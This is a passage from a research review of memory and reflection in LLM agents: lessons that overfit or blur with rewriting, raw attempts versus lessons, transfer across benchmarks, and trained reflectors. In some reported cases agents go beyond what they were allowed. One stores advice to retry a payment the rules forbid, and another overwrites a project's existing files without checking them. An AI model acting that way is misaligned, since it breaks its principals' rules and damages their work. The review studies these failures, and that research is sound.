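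When all the puzzles came from one family, the model's lessons overfitted to it. They still worked on exact repeats but failed on simple variations. Several lessons that ACE wrote for ALFWorld have the same weakness. One is meant for goals that involve heating an object and putting it somewhere, but its instruction is to put the mug in the cabinet once it is hot. Other goals in this family specify a countertop, a fridge or a shelf.

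A narrow stream can also make lessons vaguer. GPT-5 mini rewrote its lesson 50 times while seeing only a puzzle about recolouring the largest object. The first version mentioned "max size", but the last used the maximum of "a derived per-object numeric attribute" without specifying which attribute.

Zhang suggests a common cause for much of this. The model generates new text at each rewrite, then reads it as fact at the next update. Specific details are the hardest to predict from the rest of a summary, so they are the most likely to drop out. Over many rounds, the notes come to resemble the model's expectation of a good lesson.

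### The opposite of a case-bound reflection

Most of the damaged lessons here are worded as if they applied to more cases than they do, which is the opposite of the problem with a case-bound reflection. Three pieces of advice about lamps show the difference.

| Advice | Where it holds | Where an agent would use it |
|---|---|---|
| In this bedroom, the lamp is on desk 1 | One room | That room |
| To examine an object under a lamp, hold it and turn the lamp on | All goals of this kind | All goals of this kind |
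| Always illuminate targets with the desk lamp | Goals that involve a lamp | Every goal |

The first helps little with a new case, but an agent can see that it is irrelevant. The third can lead the agent to abandon a plan that would have worked. On one ARC-AGI puzzle, GPT-5.4 without memory correctly kept the largest object and passed all ten test grids. When given a lesson about keeping the most common shape, it wrote almost the same program with the wrong selection rule and passed two.

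The two failures are closely related. Reflexion's note about desk 1 did not need to identify the room, because the storage system supplied that condition. If the program had copied the note into every prompt, it would have become too broad a lesson.

To turn a reflection into a lesson, a model therefore has to remove the details specific to one case and keep those that determine when the advice holds. The two kinds of detail look alike, and a model that repeatedly shortens its notes tends to lose both. The usual remedy for case-bound notes is to make them more general, but this can make them too general if nobody tests where they apply.

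The fault also occurs outside puzzles and simulated houses. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), agents' memories of harmless sessions affected later, unrelated ones. After sessions with users who wanted emotional support, agents missed errors in mathematics, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's weaker poem 55% of the time, up from 21%. The agents applied the gentleness that suited the first users to others who needed an honest judgement.

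### Keeping the attempts instead

If rewriting loses information, the simplest alternative is to keep the attempts and put them in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues limited what GPT-5.4 could do under forced consolidation to find out which part of an update causes the damage. The model received correct solutions to 400 puzzles, one at a time, and was then tested on 50 new puzzles from the same families.

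| What the memory contained | New puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.6 |
| Lessons the model could rewrite | 43.2 |
| Lessons it could only add to | 50.0 |
| Lessons it could add or delete | 64.0 |
| Lessons written without seeing earlier ones | 70.0 |
| Solved puzzles, in words | 70.4 |
| Solved puzzles, with code | 76.6 |

Raw attempts from solved puzzles nearly doubled the score on other cases, while rewritten lessons added less than five points. Deleting old lessons helped, which suggests the model was better at discarding lessons than at editing them.

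Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model loses information the first time it writes a lesson, since even the best lessons scored below the solved puzzles with code. But those lessons did as well as the solved puzzles in words, so the gap may reflect the usefulness of the code. The three restricted versions also appear to be single runs on 50 puzzles, where the standard error is about seven points. With updates after every eight puzzles, hiding the earlier lessons no longer helped. The model couldn't spot duplicates without seeing the earlier lessons, and the notes eventually became too long for the prompt.

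The results for free choice were less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. Zhang and colleagues report that agents allowed to keep raw attempts were twice as accurate as those forced to consolidate, and that agents with only raw attempts did as well as those with free choice. In the ten-run repetitions, however, free choice led raw attempts alone by six points when updates followed every puzzle, but trailed by eight points with batches of 8 and by four with batches of 32. The researchers don't specify whether the solver in those runs could read the stored puzzles or only the lessons. When it could read only the lessons, free choice did no better than having no memory.

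The comparison on AppWorld and ALFWorld is closer to practical use. "All attempts" means the prompt contained a separate summary of each past attempt.

| Percentage solved | No memory | All attempts | ACE with correct solutions | ACE without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Qwen3.5-27B | 66 | 73 | 76 | 65 |
| AppWorld, GPT-5 mini | 14 | 23 | 10 | 13 |
| AppWorld, GPT-5.4 mini | 52 | 59 | 57 | 52 |
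| AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 66 | 60 | 74 |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 mini | 54 | 90 | 85 | 79 |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5 mini | 52 | 81 | 56 | 60 |
| ALFWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79 | 92 | 83 | 73 |

The attempts beat both versions of ACE in five of the seven rows. The ALFWorld result is solid, with the attempts scoring 91% over four repeats with GPT-5.4 mini, compared with 75% for ACE without correct solutions.

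The results on AppWorld are less clear. ACE won with Qwen3.5-27B when it had correct solutions, and with Claude Haiku 4.5 when it didn't. Its three-point lead with Qwen3.5-27B could be due to chance, since there were only 100 test tasks. ACE also had better material to learn from in that case, because it had correct solutions, while 54 of the 140 attempts behind the summaries had failed. On WebShop, workflows raised GPT-5 mini's average reward from 39 to 59 out of 100, about as much as past attempts did. Lessons can therefore match or beat past attempts, but they don't do so reliably.

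A model had also already summarised each attempt in this table, so the attempts are not entirely raw. The evidence is against merging lessons and rewriting them repeatedly, and is less relevant to writing something down once. In ExpNote, written notes even worked better than the original cases, but those cases, unlike solved ARC-AGI puzzles, did not include a worked solution.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, compared the options on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld with three open models. They also tried a compromise, in which the system stores only attempts and their outcomes. For each new case, it retrieves similar attempts and either uses them directly or writes advice from them that it discards afterwards. These are the average success rates on new cases across the nine combinations of model and benchmark.

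| Memory | Average % solved |
|---|---|
| None | 40.6 |
| Stored attempts | 53.5 |
| Stored lessons | 49.0 |
| Both | 49.3 |
| Stored attempts, with advice written for each case | 59.9 |

Stored attempts did better than stored lessons in seven of the nine combinations, and temporary advice did better than stored attempts in all nine. So lessons can add something to the attempts. Writing them late probably helps because the model can see the new case when it judges which conditions matter, whereas old lessons were written before the model had seen that case.

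Temporary advice also makes errors less persistent. Wang and colleagues point out that deleting a bad rule may not remove its effects, because the agent has already used it in attempts. A model that later draws lessons from those attempts can write the same rule again. Storing only attempts reduces this risk but does not eliminate it.

Attempts also take up far more space than lessons, and an agent that works for months would collect more of them than any prompt can hold. Zhang and colleagues accept that some abstraction will eventually be necessary, but they recommend delaying it and keeping the attempts as evidence. For example, waiting for 32 puzzles before each update raised forced consolidation's score from 43.2% to 59.0%.

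### When the agent judges its own attempts

The central test used correct solutions, which removed one source of error. In practice, an agent usually has only its own attempts and its own opinion of them. *Memory Contagion* (2026) argues that better consolidation cannot fix bad material, and reports that biased memories affected later behavior even when consolidation was perfect. The effect was detectable when 20% of memories were biased.

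Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reflection*, studied how an agent's mistakes become lessons. In their example, a customer-service agent tries to pay for a reservation change with a travel certificate, which the rules forbid. When the system rejects the payment, the agent blames the order of its steps and stores advice to reorder them and try the forbidden payment again. Zhu and colleagues call this a self-confirmation trap, in which an agent makes an error, approves of it in reflection and stores it as guidance rather than accurately recording it as a failure.

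Three annotators checked stored lessons from retail-service tasks on which at least one attempt had failed. When an agent reflected on a single attempt and stored the result directly, 22% of its lessons were traps. The share was 16% for ReasoningBank, a memory system that also relies on the model's own judgement of success, and 11% for a version that compares four attempts.

These lessons changed what agents did. Zhu and colleagues took new tasks for which the system retrieved a known trap, and ran 60 attempts with the lesson unchanged, 60 without it and 60 with a corrected version. Agents repeated the error in 50% of attempts with the unchanged lesson, 30% without it and 20% with the corrected version. They succeeded in 40%, 55% and 65%, respectively. Because the tasks were selected for having retrieved a trap, these results do not show how much traps lower scores overall.

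Lessons from direct reflection barely helped agents on new airline, retail and telecom tasks. Agents averaged 76.4% without memory and 76.5% with the lessons. On the tasks that had produced the lessons, the gain was 1.3 points.

To filter out traps, Zhu and colleagues had two different models attempt each task twice. A third model compared the four attempts and proposed lessons, and the system kept a lesson only if the first two models both approved it. The share of traps fell to 5%, and the score on new tasks rose to 85.1%. In a separate check of the approval step, 96.5% of the lessons it kept were correct, compared with 80% of those proposed, though it also rejected 18% of the correct ones. The two models reviewed only the existing records and did not test the lessons, so they can still approve a lesson that contains an error they share.

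## Moving memories between different kinds of task

Most of the lessons described so far were applied only to new cases of a familiar kind. Moving a memory to another task family or domain is harder, but it can work. In *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026), an ALFWorld agent that could retrieve past attempts only from other task families solved 59.9% of its cases, compared with 47.1% when it retrieved nothing. Attempts from the same family helped more.

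Transfer between domains has had mixed results. ExpeL's rules from HotpotQA gave a clear gain on FEVER only when GPT-4 had FEVER examples to work from as it rewrote them. *Use and Disuse* (2026) tests the same transfer, and also transfer from ALFWorld's household chores to ScienceWorld's experiments. Agents started the new domain with either their old memory or an empty one, and kept learning in both conditions. Only ACE and the paper's own system, Hippocam, did better with the old memory in both transfers.

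### Four forms of memory and six coding benchmarks

Programming is well suited to studying how memories transfer between tasks, because very different jobs share the same command line, languages and testing tools. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran a GPT-5 mini agent on six coding benchmarks and stored memories of its attempts. They then tested the agent on each benchmark using only memories from the other five.

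The benchmarks include short competition problems (LiveCodeBench), exercises in several programming languages (Aider Polyglot), bugs in real projects (SWE-bench Verified) and command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2). In ReplicationBench, the agent reproduces results from astrophysics papers, and in MLGym-Bench it improves machine-learning models.

Kim and colleagues stored the attempts in four forms, listed here from the most concrete to the most abstract:

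- A trajectory here includes only the agent's commands and their output, without its reasoning.
- A workflow is a goal and the few commands that mattered most for reaching it.
- A summary describes the task and the attempt in prose and explains why the attempt succeeded or failed.
- An insight is a piece of general advice with a title, a one-sentence description and a short explanation. The model had to leave out specific files and details.

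For each new case, a program retrieved the three memories closest in meaning. The table shows the percentage of cases that the agent solved at least once in three attempts.

| Memory from the other benchmarks | LiveCodeBench | Aider Polyglot | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | ReplicationBench | MLGym-Bench | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0 | 47.0 | 73.0 | 31.5 | 11.1 | 66.7 | 52.3 |
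| Trajectories | 94.0 | 49.0 | 77.0 | 27.0 | 12.2 | 58.3 | 53.4 |
| Workflows | 92.0 | 47.0 | 77.0 | 34.8 | 11.1 | 58.3 | 53.8 |
| Summaries | 93.0 | 46.0 | 76.0 | 37.1 | 13.3 | 66.7 | 54.6 |
| Insights | 93.0 | 47.0 | 77.0 | 36.0 | 18.9 | 75.0 | 56.0 |

Every form of memory raised the overall score, and the more abstract forms raised it more, but the differences are small. The overall scores imply about 490 cases, so the agent solved about 18 more with insights than with no memory, seven of them in ReplicationBench. The largest gain in percentage points, on MLGym-Bench, appears to be one case out of 12. The average success rate of single attempts rose by 1.9 points with insights and 0.3 with trajectories, and the three more abstract forms were within half a point of one another.

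Trajectories had the most uneven results. They gave the best scores on the first two benchmarks, but with them the agent solved about four fewer cases on Terminal-Bench 2 and one fewer on MLGym-Bench. Insights did not lower GPT-5 mini's score on any benchmark, and they raised DeepSeek V3.2's score by 2.6 points and Qwen3-Coder's by 1.8.

In ARC-AGI Stream, by contrast, solved puzzles worked better than lessons, probably because a stored program from the same family often contained the rule for the new case. Commands from one kind of programming job rarely contain the solution to a different kind of job.

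Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 classify what the insights contributed in the cases that the agent solved only with them. An algorithm or similar strategy accounted for 5.5% of the benefit. Most of the rest came from working habits, such as reading the code before editing it, making small changes, and writing a test when none exists. On a bug in Django, a framework for building websites, an insight from LiveCodeBench about writing quick tests helped the agent find a fix it had missed without memory. This advice is so general that a fixed list of good habits in every prompt might work as well. Comparing the agent with and without memory cannot rule that out.

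Kim and colleagues also compared insights by how much they revealed about their original tasks. A model tried to guess the task from each insight, and the agent then used either the 30% that revealed most or the 30% that revealed least. The agent scored 52.3% with the first group and 53.4% with the second. This fits their argument for abstraction, but the difference is small. They also give a mathematical proof that abstraction improves transfer, but the proof assumes that task-specific content is only noise in a new task, which is most of what they need to show.

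### Three kinds of negative transfer

Kim and colleagues also examined cases that the agent solved without memory but failed with it, and found three patterns. They do not sort their printed examples by pattern, but each pattern has one that fits it reasonably well.

A memory can look relevant because it shares surface features with the new case, but lead the agent to wrong assumptions. In one example, the agent retrieved the full record of a house-price prediction task. It copied the opening commands to explore and set up a different project, which led to an error.

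Remembered checks can also create false confidence. One insight was to confirm that the data files and model weights exist before starting an experiment, which could show only that training was able to start. The agent's new task was to improve a maze-solving program and train five versions of it. The agent cited the insight as a reason to run a short test instead of the full training, and failed the task.

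In the third pattern, the agent applies a practice that worked in one task to a task it doesn't suit. For a C++ exercise, the agent retrieved a workflow for creating a code file in the language R, where writing the whole file with one command had worked well. The C++ project already had files, and the agent overwrote them without checking their structure.

The maze failure came from an abstractly worded insight, so abstract wording does not prevent negative transfer. The advice was sound, but the agent had to work out what the check could establish. Rewriting a lesson repeatedly makes this harder when it removes the conditions under which the lesson holds.

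*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) found something similar to false confidence even without a change of domain. Records of earlier attempts in the same environment raised a small Qwen model's average success rate from 28.8% to 49.4%, but the agent often didn't inspect the current task or verify its work. The researchers also moved memories between four environments. The agent's success rate rose on SWE-bench bugs and fell on AppWorld, whichever of the other three environments the memories came from. These results come from one run for each of two memory policies, but they suggest that the environment the memories are moved to matters as well as their form.

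Memory can also lower an agent's score across a whole benchmark. *XferAgent* (2026) reports that, with one of the two models it tested, every competing memory method scored below an agent without memory on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants.

### ReasoningBank and general advice

The insights in Kim and colleagues' study follow the format of the memory system *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025). After each task, the model judges whether its attempt succeeded. It then writes up to three pieces of advice, drawing strategies from a success and warnings from a failure, without naming particular websites or queries. A program adds them to the store without merging or editing anything.

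When a new task arrives, the program finds the most similar past task and puts its advice in the prompt. The agent has to discuss whether each piece of advice is useful before it acts. The memory store starts empty and each task appears only once, so any improvement comes from advice saved on earlier tasks.

One task was to find the date of a customer's first purchase from an online shop. Without memory, the agent looked only at the list of recent orders and gave the date of the latest one. With advice from an earlier task, it went through the full order history and found the right date.

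On 684 WebArena tasks, ReasoningBank raised the success rates of three models that are now old: Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5% to 48.8%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 46.7% to 53.9%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 41.7% to 46.3%. Agent Workflow Memory, which uses more concrete routines, changed the same starting scores by +3.6, +0.9 and −0.9 points.

Abstract advice also made failures more useful. On WebArena's shopping tasks, learning from failures as well as successes raised ReasoningBank's score from 46.5% to 49.7% but lowered Agent Workflow Memory's from 44.4% to 42.2%. An agent can heed a warning drawn from a failed attempt, but it may repeat the mistake if it follows a routine drawn from that attempt.

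The shopping score fell steadily with advice from more past tasks, from 49.7% with one to 44.4% with four. It was 39.0% with no memory.

The evidence for transfer to distant tasks is weaker. WebArena has 29 tasks that involve several websites. Across the three models, agents succeeded in five of 87 attempts at these tasks without memory and nine of 87 with ReasoningBank. On Mind2Web, which includes 912 tasks from unfamiliar domains, the share of correct steps rose by three to five percentage points. But the agent was still adding to its memory during the test, so the advice it used may have come from earlier tasks in the same unfamiliar domain.

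Kim and colleagues compared near and distant memories more directly on three of their coding benchmarks. The agent solved 58.4% of the cases without memory, 60.1% with ReasoningBank's advice from the same benchmark, and 63.0% with insights from the other benchmarks. This doesn't show that distant memories are better, because the distant pool had 431 entries and the near one had 97, and in a separate test the agent did better as the pool grew.

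### An opposite goal and a score of −100

In *STRATA*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a trade-off between concrete and abstract memories. An agent can follow a stored procedure step by step, so a good one helps a lot but a wrong one can do serious damage. Abstract advice like ReasoningBank's is safer but leaves the agent more to work out.

Their main example is a set of ScienceWorld goals about finding a living thing. An agent without memory solved the task. Hermes, an open-source agent framework with its own memory, scored −100 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and −80 with the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It had retrieved a procedure for a similar goal that pointed in the opposite direction, and followed it exactly.

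Zhu and colleagues do not print the procedure, but a companion family of ScienceWorld tasks suggests what happened. In both families, the agent must find an object, select it with a "focus" command and move it to a certain box, but the object must be living in one family and non-living in the other. If the agent has stored the steps that worked for a non-living object, the program retrieves them for a living one because the two goals have almost the same wording. The agent then focuses on another non-living object. ScienceWorld treats this as a final failure and gives a score of −100 instead of a possible 100, whereas a memory that was merely useless would have wasted only a few moves.

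STRATA, the system that Zhu and colleagues built, stores tools, procedures for whole tasks, and general patterns drawn from groups of procedures. It ranks stored items for a new task with this formula:

score = 0.40 × content + 0.25 × purpose + 0.30 × tags + 0.05 × shared words

The first two terms measure similarity in meaning. The third is the number of shared labels for the application, operation and object, divided by the total number of distinct labels. In an invented example, the new goal is to cool tin. A stored procedure for heating tin shares the label "tin", and one for cooling lead shares "cool". The third term is 1/3 for both, although only the second procedure cools the metal.

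The tags are still useful, since removing them lowered the average score on five test sets from 72.9 to 59.8. STRATA also adds nothing to the prompt when no stored item scores at least 0.35, and it never turns a failed attempt into a procedure. But these measures cannot exclude every opposite.

To fix this, a rule adds a contrast link between two stored procedures if their operations are opposites, even if they concern different objects. When the program retrieves one procedure, it also retrieves the other with a warning not to confuse them. The table shows results with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

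| Memory | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6 | 84.0 | 34.4 |
| STRATA without contrast links | 78.7 | 89.5 | 43.8 |
| STRATA with links added by hand | 89.8 | 95.4 | 44.9 |
| STRATA with links added by rule | 96.7 | 98.6 | 45.6 |

Without the links, STRATA did no better on ScienceWorld than an empty memory. The links helped most in ScienceWorld and ALFWorld, where heating and cooling are common, and helped little on websites. This fits the explanation. But the ScienceWorld test has only 23 cases, and the score on one case can change by 200 points, so as few as three cases could account for the average gain of 18 points.

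The rule also depends on a hand-written list of only two pairs of opposites, heat/cool and create/delete. The list doesn't include living/non-living, so if the reconstruction above is right, the rule would not have caught the mistake behind the −100. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that finding opposites without a list is an open problem.

Their evidence for the trade-off is also uneven. On AppWorld's normal tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 66.9% without memory, 72.8% with ReasoningBank and 35.8% with Hermes. ReasoningBank beat an empty memory on every benchmark they used, which supports the claim that abstract advice is safe. But Hermes is a complete agent framework, and they didn't test it with its memory turned off, so it isn't clear how much of the loss came from memory. The evidence that concrete procedures are stronger comes mainly from STRATA's lead over ReasoningBank. STRATA also stores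 general patterns and deletes old entries, so its lead can't be attributed to concrete procedures alone.

### A control direction stored as a fact

The opposite can also happen within a single game. Wu, Passenger and Song (2026), in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3*, studied an agent playing games that have several levels and no instructions, so the agent has to work out the controls by trying them. Between turns it keeps only the scripts and notes it has written, but it can search a log of every move.

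In one game, a horizontal control moves two markers in opposite directions. The action that brings the markers together on level 4 moves them apart on level 5 and together again on level 6. In three runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 carried the level 4 direction over to level 5, where it was wrong.

One run then fixed the mistake by replacing the old direction in its script with the new one, but the new direction was wrong on level 6. The other two rewrote their scripts so that the agent had to supply the direction each time. On level 6 they tried both directions and found the right one within a few actions.

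The written notes did not improve in the same way. In all three runs, they stated the control's direction as a fact under each level's heading and recorded the reversal as a correction. None contained the useful lesson that the control can reverse between levels, so the agent should test it at the start of each one. The agent could not have learned from the log of level 4 alone that the direction could change, because its belief was true there.

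The mistake did little harm in this game because the agent could see the wrong movement and correct it. The run that made it twice still completed all 183 levels across the 25 games. The same kind of mistake is much worse in a setting like ScienceWorld, where one wrong action ends the attempt.

Agents mostly avoided carrying old details forward. Wu and colleagues examined seven runs with three models and found that 74% of the scripts written before a change of level were never reused or rewritten afterwards. When the agent did rewrite a script, it tended to keep the rules of the game and replace the layout of the level. A much weaker Qwen model sometimes did the reverse. In one game, its level 2 script took the step size as an input, but its level 3 version fixed the size as a constant.

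### Adapting a memory before use

When only some details of a memory are out of date, a program may be able to correct them before the agent reads it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a method called MATE to do this, described in *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*. They tested it with successful ALFWorld attempts recorded under an older set of commands, some of which no longer matched the current ones.

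For each new case, the program retrieves ten of these attempts. MATE removes their old instructions and extracts each action with the observations before and after it. It then replaces outdated commands using a fixed list and shortens the result. None of these steps uses a language model. The table shows the percentage of 134 cases solved by two Qwen2.5 models, which are now old.

| What the agent received | 14B model | 72B model |
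|---|---|---|
| No retrieved attempts | 72.4 | 87.3 |
| Attempts as recorded | 20.1 | 69.4 |
| The same attempts, cut to about 2,000 tokens | 23.1 | 80.6 |
| Full attempts with updated commands | 82.1 | 88.1 |
| MATE | 81.3 | 93.3 |

Records of past successes lowered the smaller model's score by 52 points. Shortening the records hardly helped, but updating 19 of the 877 lines raised the score above its level without any records. The score of a newer model, GPT-5.4 mini, also fell, from 78.4% to 59.7%, when it received the records without the updates.

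MATE scored 9 points higher than no memory with the smaller model and 6 points higher with the larger one, but only the 6-point gain was statistically significant. When the stored attempts already used the current commands, the smaller model did slightly better with the full records (79.9%) than with MATE (76.9%). Full records also did better than MATE on TravelPlanner, a test of planning trips under many constraints. Li and colleagues therefore recommend adapting memories selectively.

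MATE works because someone had a list of the commands that had changed. Nobody has such a list when a memory moves to a different kind of task, so a language model would have to decide what to change. Kim and colleagues had the model rewrite retrieved insights to suit each new case. On three of their benchmarks, the agent solved 60.8% of the cases with the rewritten insights and 63.0% with the originals.

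Wang and colleagues found the opposite with stored attempts, which worked better when a model first turned them into advice for the current case. The stored attempts came from the same benchmark as the new case and still contained the details of what had happened. An insight leaves out most of these details, so the model may have little to adapt. Kim and colleagues suggest another reason, that what an agent will need to know is hard to predict before it starts the task.

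## Training models to write or absorb lessons that transfer

Most of the systems described so far use a general-purpose model to write lessons, and improve only how a program selects, tests or stores them. Researchers also train the model itself, either to write better lessons for other cases or to absorb past experience into its weights so that it can use the experience without reading notes.

### A reflector that writes for unseen cases

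Earlier projects to train a reflector, such as *ReflectEvo* by Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), scored it on retries of the case it had just reflected on. Shalev and colleagues instead give the actor a single attempt at each case. Their loop, called In-context Training, has three steps:

1. The actor attempts a batch of three or five cases from one task family.
2. The reflector reads the actor's system prompt (its standing instructions), the trajectories and the results. It writes an analysis and a complete new system prompt.
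3. The actor attempts a new batch from the same family with the new prompt, and the reflector revises the prompt again.

The actor and the reflector both start as Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model. Each round receives only the latest prompt and trajectories, so an early lesson is lost unless the reflector keeps copying it.

To collect training material, the researchers ran this loop 128 times with the untrained model, for four rounds each, and saved every prompt with its batch. During training, the reflector writes eight new prompts for a saved batch, and the actor replays that batch with each of them. GRPO then makes the reflector more likely to write prompts like those that scored above the group's average, and less likely to write prompts like the rest. The actor's weights stay fixed. For a batch of *k* cases, the reward for a new prompt *p* is the actor's average score:

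reward(*p*) = (1/*k*) × [S(*x*₁, *p*) + … + S(*x*ₖ, *p*)]

The reflector has just read these same cases, so the reward measures success on a retry. A prompt could earn it by naming the drawer that held a spoon. Such a fact helps with only one case in the batch, so general advice has some advantage. But the main pressure to write lessons that help with other cases comes from the reflector's instructions, which ask for better performance on "future tasks". Shalev and colleagues consider this wording essential to prevent overfitting, though they did not train a reflector without it. They also did not try a reward based on new cases, which would have measured transfer directly. GEPA also reruns the same batch, but only as a first filter before testing prompts on its validation set.

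A reflector trained on heating goals could also memorise one good heating prompt and write it every time, whatever the trajectories contained. Testing on new heating cases would not reveal this, so Shalev and colleagues tested on new families of tasks. In ALFWorld these were cooling an object and placing two objects, and in MiniHack they were four small games, such as finding an item and reading it. The split rules out a memorised prompt, although cooling closely resembles heating, with a fridge in place of a microwave.

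The table shows the percentage of cases solved. The column headings give the number of attempts the reflector read in each round.

| Task family | Starting prompt | Untrained, 3 | Trained, 3 | Untrained, 5 | Trained, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Cool and Place | 13.3 | 42.4 | 49.2 | 38.8 | 48.0 |
| ALFWorld, Pick Two | 27.7 | 34.6 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 41.2 |
| MiniHack, Dark | 35.0 | 48.4 | 51.9 | 42.8 | 48.1 |
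| MiniHack, Read | 29.1 | 34.7 | 38.4 | 32.2 | 40.0 |
| MiniHack, PutOn | 24.8 | 26.6 | 30.0 | 22.8 | 34.1 |
| MiniHack, Zap | 10.4 | 18.8 | 14.1 | 23.1 | 27.8 |

On Cool and Place, most of the improvement came without training. The untrained 7B model raised the score from 13.3% to 42.4% after reading three attempts per round, and training added another seven points. The starting prompt describes only the game and the response format, with no worked examples, so even basic information about the environment could help a lot.

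Training improved the score in 11 of the 12 comparisons, by an average of 3.4 points with three attempts and 8.5 with five. The gain on Pick Two is clear, but the gains on Cool and Place are only about one and a half standard errors because scores varied a lot between runs.

### The best of ten prompts

Each run of the loop produced ten prompts. The reflectors' scores in the table come from the best of the ten, which Shalev and colleagues chose using the same cases they scored it on. The starting prompt's score is a plain average.

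This makes both reflectors look better than they are relative to the starting prompt. The starting prompt's score varied by chance, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points on Pick Two. The best of ten identical copies should score about one and a half standard deviations above the average, or roughly 38%. The untrained reflector did worse than that, and the trained one was only three to five points above it. By the same rough estimate, the best of ten copies would have reached about 39% on Read and 33% on PutOn, close to the trained reflector's scores. On Cool and Place it would have reached only about 20%, so the trained reflector's large improvement there is real.

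Both reflectors had ten tries, which makes the comparison between them fairer, though a reflector whose prompts vary more gains more when the best one is picked. Shalev and colleagues also chose which saved version of each trained reflector to test by its "validation performance". If they used the same evaluation cases to make that choice, the trained reflectors had a further advantage.

They also conclude that the reflector keeps improving its prompts after the fourth round, where its training stopped. But their graph shows the best score so far, which cannot fall. If all ten prompts were equally good, 60% of the top-scoring prompts would come after round four. The actual share was between 32.5% and 55%, depending on the reflector. Ties, which go to the earlier prompt, may explain some of the shortfall, but these figures are not evidence of continued improvement.

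A successful lesson can be rough. One of the prompts for cooling goals tells the actor to consider "the fridge and side tables" and to go there first to pick up the object and cool it, although a side table is only a place where the actor might find the object, not cool it. The advice still includes the appliance the actor needs, and it applies in any kitchen.

### From grid-world games to household chores

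In a harder test, Shalev and colleagues used the reflectors trained on MiniHack to write prompts for all six ALFWorld task families. The reflector trained on batches of five averaged 54.0%, compared with 48.2% for the untrained reflector. Its largest gain was on heating, from 21.9% to 40.6%, but it did worse than the untrained reflector on cooling and on simple placing.

The reflector trained on batches of three did worse than the untrained model on all six families, averaging 43.9% against 52.3%. The researchers attribute this to small batches of hard cases producing too few successes to learn from. The same reflector had beaten the untrained model on three of the four new MiniHack games, so it had apparently learned habits that suited the games but lowered its scores in the houses.

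In the later study *RLPE*, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model as a reflector, which reads ten attempts by a larger model and writes one prompt for it. The reward again comes from rerunning the cases that the reflector has read, but the study reports the average score of ten prompts on separate test questions, which avoids the best-of-ten problem. On Enigmata, a set of puzzles, the larger model solved about 35% with a plain prompt, 40% with prompts from the untrained reflector, 52% with prompts from the trained one and 45% with prompts from GPT-5.6 Sol. On PlanBench, a set of block-stacking problems, it solved 47% with the trained reflector's prompts, 51% with GEPA's and 58% with Claude Opus 5's.

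Singhal and colleagues trained a separate reflector for each benchmark and then tested it on more questions from that benchmark, so it could have memorised a good prompt. To address this, they also tested the reflectors on JustLogic, a set of logic problems that none of them had trained on. All of the reflectors beat the untrained model and roughly matched Claude Opus 5, so part of the skill was general.

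### Learning to explain, without keeping the explanation

A trained reflector still produces text that the actor has to read. Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, tried to do without the text. Their model attempts a programming task, then writes four explanations of what it did, based on a shortened record of the attempt, the final code change and the test results. Training makes the model more likely to produce those explanations when given the same record. In symbols, it minimises

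loss = −(1/*T*) × Σ log p(*r*ⱼ | *h*, *r*₁, …, *r*ⱼ₋₁)

where *h* is the record, *r*ⱼ is the *j*th token of an explanation, and *T* is the total number of explanation tokens. The model's actions are part of *h*, so training never rewards or penalises them directly. SRPO, by contrast, trains the model's choices. At the next task the model receives no notes, and any benefit has to come from its changed weights.

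The model, Qwen3.5-4B, trained on 767 problems from real software projects. The table shows its scores on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified after different kinds of training.

| Training | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 44.2 |
| Imitating its own attempts, right or wrong | 47.0 |
| Fixed set of explanations, written before training | 48.0 |
| GRPO, rewarding successful attempts | 48.0 |
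| New explanations written throughout training | 49.2 |

On SWE-bench Pro, which has harder problems, the score rose from 23.9% to 29.0%, compared with 25.3% for GRPO. (The abstract gives 26.8% instead of 29.0%, but the detailed count is 212 of 731.) The gains on both benchmarks are carry-over gains.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from reflection. The model gained 2.8 of the five points on SWE-bench Verified just by imitating its own attempts, including the failures. The closest comparison is between those attempts and the fixed set of explanations, because the untrained model produced both in advance. The model scored one point higher, or five problems, when trained on the explanations, but the standard error of each score is about two points.

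There is better evidence that the content of the explanations affects later actions. After each success, Light and colleagues had another copy of the model explain how it could have finished sooner. The model took 13% fewer turns in later attempts, although training did not penalise length. They also used GPT-6 Astra to label individual steps in old attempts as correct or incorrect. After ten rounds of training on explanations, 32% of the correct steps and 21% of the incorrect ones became more likely. With GRPO, the shares were 44% and 45%. This supports Shinn and colleagues' argument for giving feedback in words rather than scores.

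The explanations range from general to case-bound. In one failed attempt, the agent fixed a clash between two uses of the name "session" in one function but missed the same clash in a related one. The lesson in its explanation was to check related functions whenever an internal name could collide with a user-supplied one. After successfully repairing Pact, a testing tool, the model wrote a lesson for cases where a test using Pact's context manager raises an exception and later tests fail, which would rarely apply outside that library.

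In a further experiment, doubling the training weight of reusable lessons raised the solve rate by 3.1 points, and doubling the weight of task-specific corrections raised it by 3.8 points. Each figure has a standard error of about two points, and the test used the same 64 problems as the training, so the experiment could not show which kind of content transfers better.

Light and colleagues tested transfer only from one set of software problems to another, not to other kinds of work. They also did not check whether the explanations were true, and they acknowledge that training could reinforce mistaken ones.

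### Self-Direction: one small repair for each failure

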